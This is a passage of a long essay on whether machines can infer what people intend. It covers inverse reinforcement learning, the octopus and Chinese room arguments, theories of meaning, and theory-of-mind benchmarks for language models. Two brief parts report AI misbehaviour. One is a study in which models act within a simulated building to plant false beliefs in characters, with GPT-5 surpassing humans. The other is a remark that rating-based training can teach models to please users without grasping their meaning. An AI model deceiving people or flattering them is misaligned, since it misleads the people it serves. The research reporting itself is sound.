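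A reward function is also closer to a desire than to an intention. The two claimants might value money equally and differ only in what they believed about the box and what they planned to do. So a program could recover their reward functions perfectly and still fail to identify which of them had cheated.

### Goals with the sign reversed

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that remains however many environments the observer sees. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases, and the observer sees only π, not R or p.

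A reversed planner, −p, does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If this planner receives the opposite reward, −R, the two minus signs cancel and the result is again π, since −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A sensible claimant who wants larger payments therefore behaves exactly like one who wants smaller payments and always chooses the worst way to get them, and both would enter the same figure on any form the agency could design.

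Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, may not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the person has no preferences and simply follows the policy π, or that all they want is to do exactly what they do. A realistic explanation has to include a lot of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the absurd ones.

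"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. In practice, a designer can simply rule out a perfectly irrational claimant, but milder irrationality is more of a problem. For example, a claimant who fully intends to co-operate may still leave the agency's letters in a drawer because opening them is frightening.

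Knowing about a bias can even make goals easier to infer. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever it wants, so its choice reveals nothing about its goal. An over-optimistic agent risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward it prefers. But the observer has to assume the right bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common models of how behaviour depends on rewards, and finds that small errors in a model, for example about how much people discount the future, can lead to large errors in the rewards it infers. Researchers can reduce these errors by building in more psychology, but Skalse and Abate think they will never realistically have an error-free model of human behaviour.

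Imperfect inferences can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. Travellers benefit even if the inferred preferences are wrong in ways that never affect a route. A finding of dishonesty is different because its purpose is to establish what the person intended. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction, arguing that a program needs people's true preferences if it is meant to understand their motives, but not if it only imitates them.

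An observer who can't single out one explanation for an agent's behaviour may still be able to narrow the range. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assuming that the observed AI is competent and picks what it believes is best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed. The AI's preference for one treatment over the other could in principle lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Its past behaviour narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer still can't tell which treatment it would choose. In other cases, the observer can rule out some choices.

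### People see only behaviour too

Like machines, caseworkers, jurors and friends see only what other people do, say and write. If the sceptical argument proved that machines can't know anyone's intentions, it would prove the same about people. But people often do know what others intend, at least in the ordinary sense in which we know that a man running towards a departing bus wants to catch it, so the argument must be wrong.

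Armstrong and Mindermann agree that their result also applies to human observers. But people judge each other's preferences and lapses all the time, and often reach the same judgement, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. Human observers have the same gap in their evidence as machines, but something fills it. A defender of human judgement can accept this and say that machines lack whatever fills the gap. There are three main candidates for what that is.

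A shared human nature is one thing that helps people infer each other's intent. A caseworker knows without training that people skim forms and dread official envelopes, and this knowledge provides reasonable priors and a rough idea of how people plan. A machine doesn't need to be human to use this information. Its designers can build some of it in, as Baker and colleagues did with rough rationality, and the machine can learn more from cases where people's aims are already known. People also interpret behaviour less uniformly than a shared human nature would suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions also contribute to bias when people attribute more intention to wrongdoers from a rival group, as they did in the experiments on political and racial groups.

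Another candidate is simulation. Some philosophers and psychologists think we understand other people mainly by imagining ourselves in their position and seeing what we would decide. A caseworker who imagines facing the box with a payslip in hand may be inclined to enter the take-home figure, and realise how easy the mistake is. Simulation works less well the more the two people differ. An official who handles the form every day might find it hard to imagine misreading it.

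Inverse planning is a kind of simulation, since the program works out what an agent with each goal would do and compares the results with what happened. Baker and colleagues suggest that people reuse their own ability to plan in a similar way. A caseworker's imagination has human habits and weaknesses, whereas a program's planner has them only if someone built them in or the program learned them. But a program can estimate how many people misread a box on a form without having filled one in.

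The last candidate is the chance to question the person, which I think matters most in practice. Answers are behaviour too, but someone who can ask questions isn't limited to the behaviour already observed. A machine can also ask questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot uses a few demonstrations to infer what a person wants, states its conclusions in plain language and prompts the person to correct them with further demonstrations.

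However, someone teaching a robot wants it to get the answer right, while a claimant who faces a penalty may not. If the agency asked both claimants which figure they thought it wanted, both would probably say take-home pay. The answer is more useful when it leads to something the agency can check, such as a message in which the claimant asked a friend what the box meant. A program could ask that follow-up question as well as a caseworker could. If it only receives closed files, that is because the organisation that installed it chose to use it that way.

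### Is there always an intention to find?

In the sceptical argument, an intention is a definite fact hidden behind the behaviour. The philosophers W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave reasons to doubt that there is always such a fact.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", provided the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to match. Quine argued that two incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say, and that nothing would then make one manual correct rather than the other.

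Davidson extended the problem from the meaning of words to the beliefs and desires of speakers. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what they mean, but mainly learns what they believe by understanding what they say. *Radical Interpretation* (1973) addresses this with a principle of charity. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the world, and attributes mistakes where they help make sense of the rest of what the speaker says. Davidson thought no one could be interpreted without this principle, because we would have no reason to attribute beliefs or desires to a creature that made no sense by our standards.

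This suggests an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed claimant. On Davidson's view, saying that someone wants smaller payments but fails in every attempt to get them misuses the word "want", so the agency has no hidden possibility to rule out. Charity doesn't help much with milder cases, though, because the claimant looks reasonably rational whether we assume an honest mistake or fraud.

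Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. In an example that Bellot and colleagues draw from his work, a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes. Dennett thought that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that this strategy reliably predicts. In his view, if two interpretations predicted equally well in every possible circumstance, there would be no further fact about which was true. He expected such ties to be rare, and compared them to a crossword with two complete solutions, which is possible to construct but gets harder as the grid gets bigger.

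The difference between the two claimants is still real, because they would behave differently in some circumstances. If a friend had privately explained the box before they submitted the form, the mistaken claimant would have typed 1,200 and the cheat would still have typed 900. So even on Dennett's view there is a fact about which of them cheated, although the file may contain no evidence of it.

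Other claimants are harder to classify. A claimant might have half suspected that 900 was the wrong figure, felt uneasy and avoided thinking about it. There may be no precise fact about whether this person knew the entry was false. If a system reports a 57% probability of deceit, the uncertainty might come from missing evidence, which the agency could try to collect. But for this claimant, the agency could read every message they ever sent and still have no basis for choosing between "knew" and "suspected".

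## Whether a system trained on text can understand what people mean

The best evidence about the two claimants might be in writing, such as a message in which one of them asks a friend what the box means. A program can only use that message if it can work out what the writer meant. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained on nothing but text can't learn to do this. Their argument goes roughly like this:

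1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and to understand an expression is to work back from it to the intent.
2. A language model learns only from expressions.
3. Nobody can learn how expressions relate to intents from the expressions alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn to understand language.

A communicative intent is what someone is trying to achieve by saying something, such as passing on information, asking for help or being sociable. Bender and Koller represent meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey. A listener starts with the standing meaning of e, which stays the same whoever says it, and infers i from the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that this means putting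 a hand inside their coat.

To support premise 3, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the working code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without showing it what any program does when run, and then asking it to run one. They admit the test is ridiculous, but use it to show that the training data lacks the information the model needs and that more code of the same kind wouldn't add it. They also deny that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers pick up a new word from someone attending to the same object, but not from someone behind a screen.

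### The octopus and the Chinese room

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

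The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful only because A assumes that the sender means something by it. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus has no idea what A is talking about. Bender and Koller gave the same emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

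Current models would give A usable advice. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) objects that a conclusion illustrated with GPT-2 applies less to newer systems. Bender and Koller had anticipated that a model might do better with more text, and replied that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But that follows only if the octopus can't generalise from the messages it has seen, which is part of what they needed to show.

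The philosopher John Searle published a similar thought experiment in 1980. A man who speaks English but no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols to other symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers that look like a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand language merely by running a program, since it also only follows rules for manipulating symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a broader conclusion of the argument, that minds must come from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

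Searle assumes perfect answers and argues that understanding is still missing. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text would eventually give bad answers. Good advice about the bear therefore counts against Bender and Koller but not against Searle. Searle's argument applies to any program, whatever its training, while Bender and Koller's applies only to systems that learn from text alone.

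Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him, there would then be nothing "in the system that isn't in him", and he still wouldn't understand. Defenders of this "systems reply" object that a man who runs a program in his head might host an understanding he has no access to. Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causes in the world. Searle thought the cameras would just supply more symbols. A further reply is that we only know that other people understand Chinese from how they behave, so we should judge the room the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we find out that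 someone has it.

Even if Searle is right about understanding, the room could still represent intent. Suppose someone passes in three slips about a missed train and then asks "What now?" For the man to answer well, his notes have to contain something that depends on the questioner's wish to get home, and his rules have to use it. (A look-up table could work without such notes, but it would need an entry for every possible conversation.) A room with these notes and rules meets the definition of representing intent, even though the man doesn't know that anyone missed a train.

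### Whether meaning requires contact with things

The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this connection between words and things, which philosophers call reference, isn't what gives most words their meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" both have meanings, although justice isn't an object and a perpetual motion machine can't exist. We can also imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps that exist only online and stamps larger than a house. Something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

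On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. A model that learns how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill also cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space without seeing any colours. In other work, a few examples linking words to real properties were enough to align a model's internal structure with the structure of those properties. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the lists of numbers that language models use for words onto those that vision models use for images. So if someone showed the octopus a few labelled objects, it might be able to identify the coconut without a label.

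*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether learning from text counts as learning meaning depends partly on the theory of meaning. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished what a phrase refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses. A model with no access to Venus might still capture these senses.

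But Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intents, and reference is only part of that. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that models lack some knowledge of the goals and desires that drive how people use words. That gap matters much more for judging people than never having seen a coconut. A model might represent exactly how "earnings" relates to "tax" and "payslip" but still fail to identify what a claimant wanted when they wrote to a friend about the box.

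Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but argue that reference is easy to achieve. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only real belief about "Peano" fits Gödel alone. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This view is called externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head.

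Training text has the same kind of history, so a model's words might refer to things too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the required sense, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Ostertag (2025) criticises the theory itself in *Language Models and Externalism*, arguing that a word's history doesn't generally explain what it refers to. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, criticise it from an internalist position, on which meaning is found in the speaker's mind.

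Even if externalism is correct, it does little to show that a model understands what people mean. Luke's word refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him. A model's words could likewise refer to a claimant and the claimant's intentions without the model grasping either. Mandelkern and Linzen recognise this difference between reference and understanding, and note that Bender and Koller were asking whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world, which is separate from whether its words stand in that relation.

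### Traces of intention in text

Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill argue that human concepts likewise produced the text that models learn from, so a model may be able to infer some of those concepts from the text. They also cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although AlphaFold had never seen a zinc ion, it often inferred exactly where one belonged and arranged the protein around it.

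The same reasoning applies to intentions. Bender and Koller agree that the octopus learns "a reflection" of A's and B's intents, but they think it is too weak to recover the intents themselves. But the octopus hears only two people chatting. Written language also includes novels, court judgments, apologies and arguments about what someone meant by a remark, and these often describe a remark together with the intention behind it and its consequences. Bender and Koller could answer that a description of an intention is only more text. That may matter for understanding, but to track intent a system only needs to learn which intentions go with which words in which situations, and it can learn this from descriptions.

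*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined whether models internally represent two communicative intents. The researchers wrote messages about 60 objects that all ended in nearly the same way, by presenting the object and saying that it now worked, but opened differently. Some openings suggested that the user wanted to share an achievement, and others asked for criticism. The researchers tested their probes on wordings not used to train them and found that models represented the user's intent more reliably than they acted on it. The openings made the intent fairly plain, so the task was easier than interpreting a letter from someone who is hiding something.

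There is also a limit on how much anyone can recover from words alone. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, express it with measures of uncertainty:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the speaker's intended meaning, U is the utterance and C is the context, including the situation and the earlier conversation. H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once a listener has the words. It is the sum of H(M | U, C), the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and I(M; C | U), the uncertainty that only the context can remove. Cheng and Cotterell prove an upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from the words, and this limit falls as H(M | U) rises.

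Suppose a claimant texts "It was 900" in reply to a question. Half the people who send those words mean their pay before tax and half mean their take-home pay, so the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If the question always makes clear which they mean, seeing it removes that uncertainty. A system that sees the question could then be right every time, but one that sees only the reply can't be right more than half the time, however much text it has learned from.

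Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on 904,996 short lines of subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, and did so in about a fifth of these lines. The task was to work out which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. A simple rule, which was to copy the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guess "I", was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal activity of six language models did hardly any better, even though three of the models had also been trained on images. The theoretical maximum was about 93%. Larger models might get closer to it but couldn't exceed it without more information than the line. Viewers have little trouble because they can see who is talking to whom.

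A person reading the subtitles one line at a time would face the same limit, so this doesn't show that machines in particular can't understand people. It does mean that an organisation should give whoever reads a claimant's message the rest of the conversation too.

### What current models learn from

Bender and Koller said their argument doesn't cover systems that learn from more than text. They wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that its training data also represents communicative intents. Their examples of such data include photographs, signs of whether a listener understood, and tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs.

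Developers now use all three kinds of information. Many of the most powerful models process images and sound, as Keller and Eisenmann note. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which Cheng and Cotterell say provide information about whether communication succeeded that ordinary text lacks. If a user asks for a shorter letter and the model writes a longer one, a rater will probably mark it down. Developers also have models write programs, run the programs, and reward the models when the programs pass their tests, which provides the information missing from the Java example. Premise 2 described GPT-2 fairly well, but it isn't true of the systems organisations use today.

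Not all of these additions help a model understand intent. Photographs would help the octopus find a coconut, but they reveal little about why someone wrote a letter. Ratings are more relevant, but raters reward answers they like, and a model can learn to please users without learning what they meant. Raters also mostly see cases where the user wants the model to understand, whereas a claimant who is hiding something doesn't want that. A rater who doesn't know the truth can't correct a model that has been misled.

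### From full minds to meaningless output

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the most generous view of language models, that they are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from an observation any user can make, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then argue that mental capacities usually come together: something that answers questions has knowledge, something that acts has intentions, and something with intentions has goals.

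Some people who believe ChatGPT understands us think we should ignore the thought experiment about an octopus that learns to converse by eavesdropping on people's messages. They argue that hundreds of millions of people have judged from long experience that ChatGPT understands them, and that a few readers' reactions to a strange story can't outweigh that. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably suspect him, even though we can imagine a story in which he is innocent. In their view, a sceptic would have to name a specific feature that minds need and show that language models lack it.

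This demand is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Jones's knife is incriminating because innocent people rarely stand over corpses with knives, and fluent answers are strong evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would be unlikely to produce them. Developers train language models to continue human text, so we would expect fluent answers whether or not the models understand. Cappelen and Dever rely on people being excellent at detecting minds, but people learned that skill by dealing with other people. Bender and Koller recall that users became attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, even though they knew it was a program.

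At the other extreme, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a sentence gets a definite meaning on a particular occasion only from the intentions of whoever produces it. If a model has no such intentions, its sentences mean nothing, however easily we read meaning into them. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also still deny that models have "understanding" or "communicative intent", in a passage that *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes and disputes. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that chatbots lack communicative intentions but denies that this makes their words meaningless.

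The dispute about output concerns a system's own intentions, so it has little bearing on whether the system can grasp a claimant's intentions. Experts still disagree about whether language models understand what people mean. Some credit the models with human-like capacities, while others attribute their performance to shallow pattern matching. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, which better test scores are unlikely to settle.

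### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that machines lack judgement. He called what current AI does reckoning, which is calculation with representations, and he allowed that it can be extremely powerful. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) quotes his definition of judgement as "deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

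Smith holds that someone who judges has to care about the difference between the world and their picture of it, and give up the picture when it doesn't fit the world. Suppose a program wrongly reports that the mistaken claimant is probably a cheat. A programmer may correct the error, but it doesn't matter to the program. A good caseworker who made the same mistake would be troubled and feel bound to put it right. Luka Zurkic takes a similar view in *Meaning Without Experience*, published in Daily Philosophy. He describes understanding as participation in a world where things matter to us, and writes that machines can't care, take responsibility or suffer consequences.

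Smith's view doesn't rule out a system that represents intent. Reckoning requires representations to calculate with, and one of them could carry information about what a claimant was trying to do. Smith would say that this representation has meaning only for the people who use the system. But it can still affect the verdict, so Smith is denying only that the system understands in the strongest sense.

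Understanding an intention also probably doesn't require everything Smith asks of judgement. A good con artist knows what their victims want, fear and plan, but has no ethical commitment to them. The con artist does have something to gain or lose, so understanding might still require a stake of some kind. Smith's full standard better describes what we want from someone who decides another person's case. Many human officials fall short of it, such as a caseworker who ticks boxes without caring whether the answers are right, which is also reckoning in Smith's sense.

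### Which arguments bear on tracking

Searle and Smith could both accept that a machine gives the right answer whenever a person's intention changes, because their arguments challenge only the claim that it understands. Bender and Koller go further. On their view, a system trained only on text can't reliably infer intents from words, so it would neither represent intents properly nor track them in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can test this prediction on new stories. If current models pass, Bender and Koller can still say that the extra training made the difference, but then their argument wouldn't apply to the systems in use.

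Cheng and Cotterell's limit applies to tracking by both people and machines, but giving the reader more context raises that limit. Recovering what someone meant to say is only part of the task. Bender and Koller warn against confusing communicative intent with the truth, since speakers can be mistaken, like the first claimant, or lying, like the second.

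## What tests of mental-state reasoning show

Most tests of whether language models can work out what people have in mind come from child psychology. They measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict behaviour. A tester tells a short story, then asks what a character thinks, wants or will do. Right answers are evidence that a model tracks mental states, however it does so.

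### Maxi's chocolate and Jill's curtains

The best-known of these is the false-belief test. In a version from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), Maxi and his mother keep some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi still thinks the chocolate is there. A child who says "green" is reporting where it really is. When Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tried a story like this in 1983, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine. Like Maxi, the claimant who honestly typed 900 was acting sensibly on a false belief.

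Other tests deal more directly with intention. In a hinting test, for example, someone near a closed window says it's a bit hot, and the reader has to realise that they want it opened. Irony tests check whether the reader can tell that a speaker doesn't mean their words literally. In "strange stories", the reader has to explain why a character says something untrue, perhaps to spare someone's feelings.

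Faux pas tests use stories in which someone gives offence without meaning to. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The reader has to recognise both that Jill will be hurt and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. If Lisa had known, her remark would have been an insult.

### How GPT-4 did

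In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind had emerged in them as a by-product of learning language. In one of his stories, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote *Help or Hinder*, then changed the story to make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate, as if it were responding to the familiar version of the story.

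In a later and much larger study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people across several experiments. They also wrote new stories in case the models had seen the published ones in training. GPT-4 and the human participants were almost always right about false beliefs. GPT-4 scored higher than people on hints, irony and strange stories, but clearly lower on faux pas.

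The faux pas stories end with a question such as "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?", and only "no" counts as correct. GPT-4 recognised that Lisa's remark would hurt Jill, but usually replied that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer that Lisa didn't know, it might have seen this as one possibility but been unable to rank it above the others, or it might have judged it the most likely but avoided committing to it.

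To find out, they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now got every story right. But a model that always answered "didn't know" would also have got them all right, so the researchers wrote six more stories in three versions each. One version suggested that the speaker didn't know, one suggested that they did, and one was neutral. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, as did those of 900 people. GPT-4 was also unsure about the neutral versions in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 responses from people.

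LLaMA2-70B had scored higher than people on the original faux pas test. On the new stories, its answers didn't differ significantly between the neutral versions and the versions implying that the speaker knew. Its earlier success may therefore have come from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know. An agency could be misled in the same way if it tested a fraud detector only on honest mistakes, because a program that never flagged anyone would get a perfect score.

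Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop it making things up. I hesitate to call this caution a failure, at least when it comes to judging people. The story never says that Lisa didn't know, and a caseworker would often be right to decline to say from a file whether a claimant knew what "earnings" meant.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Current models do well on simple false-belief stories, so researchers have made the stories harder, often by nesting one belief inside another. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This is called a fourth-order question because it has four layers of belief. But if all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where they saw it go. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order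 questions needed a separate event for each layer.

A test written by You and colleagues has 1,000 questions that require reasoning about mental states, with 200 for each order from first to fifth. The table gives the percentage that each of four models answered correctly without special prompting.

| Model | First order | Second order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 32.5 |
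| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 14.5 |

People found these questions hard too. They got 33.3% right overall and about 9% on fourth- and fifth-order questions, although they couldn't reread the stories and saw only three of them.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from combining the facts. The models averaged 55.2% accuracy when they reasoned step by step about the narrative versions, and 76.6% when they only had to write down who saw or heard what and an ordinary program looked up the answers.

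Few moral judgements depend on what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, but judging a lie usually requires second-order reasoning, about what one person thinks another believes, because a claimant who lies is counting on what the agency will believe. The four models averaged only 44.6% on second-order questions. The test stories are deliberately intricate, and most case files would be easier to follow, but a model that does well on the story of Maxi's chocolate could still lose track of a deception involving several people.

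### Predicting people and acting on the prediction

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock every time. Anyone who notices this will start playing paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that several language models noticed the pattern and went on playing all three moves about equally often. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do or describe their mental states, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour accordingly. They measure the functional kind by regret:

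regret = (r\*₁ − r₁) + (r\*₂ − r₂) + … + (r\*_T − r_T)

Here r₁ is what the player earns in the first round, r\*₁ is what the best possible player would have earned, and T is the number of rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who never changes move, the best player earns 1 point per round and a random player averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. Meta's Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. If it had played the winning reply to its predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05.

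GPT-4 had a similar problem in a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. People usually take turns, as van Duijn and colleagues report. GPT-4 could predict the turn-taking when asked, but chose its own favourite every round. It coordinated better once the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from 2025 and earlier, using the same prompt for both. In one game, participants played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to their play over 150 rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.55, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's 0.53. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37,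 but 0.56 when it had to predict the employer's choice first.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs, each reasoning a step further ahead than the last. GPT-5 beat the human average against all of them. It also did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But people had only three seconds per move, while GPT-5 could reason at length and see the history of play. Still, GPT-5 clearly used its predictions about its opponents, which Llama-2 had failed to do.

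Another way to test this is to have a model change what somebody believes. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models and 40 people a simulated building in which they could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about where her toy is, for instance, the player has to get her out of the room before moving it. The models also answered questions about matching stories in which the same beliefs had already come about. Slater and colleagues' counts for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs give these pass rates for the four strongest models:

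| Model | Answering questions about the beliefs | Producing the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of these models could usually predict what a character would believe but often failed to bring that belief about. GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to outperform the human participants. It even succeeded at 74 tasks despite answering the matching questions incorrectly. However, the characters in this building did exactly as they were told, which makes them easier to deceive than real people.

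A third study, *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It tested 14 models on real conversations, including counselling sessions and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. Most models were good at describing a speaker's state of mind. The researchers then gave each model a written profile of that state of mind, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. GPT-5 chose correctly 15 to 17% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 80 to 87% of the time. On a sample of 20 items, Gemini 3 Pro and an expert in coding dialogue both scored 80%, while a professional counsellor got all 20 right.

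Yadav and colleagues call this a failure of functional theory of mind, but by Riemer and colleagues' definition the task is closer to a test of literal theory of mind, since the model predicts a conversation without taking part in it. A score well below chance suggests that something about the wrong options led the models to choose them. When the researchers replaced those options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to between 62% and 95%. Performance also improved as they restored more of the original conversation. An organisation would normally give a model the conversation, so the low scores in this test probably exaggerate how badly models would do in practice.

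The gap between predicting and acting therefore exists in many models, but it isn't a fixed limit of language models. By 2025 it had disappeared for GPT-5 in Slater and colleagues' building. A good score on story questions doesn't show that a different model will use its predictions well, so an organisation would have to test that model on the task itself.

### Have the models memorised the tests?

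The Maxi story and its answer are widely available online, so a model might have memorized the answer. To rule this out, *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) used a program that generates new stories by moving characters around at random. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 answered a classic false-belief story correctly every time, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4 got 75% right and R1 got 87%.

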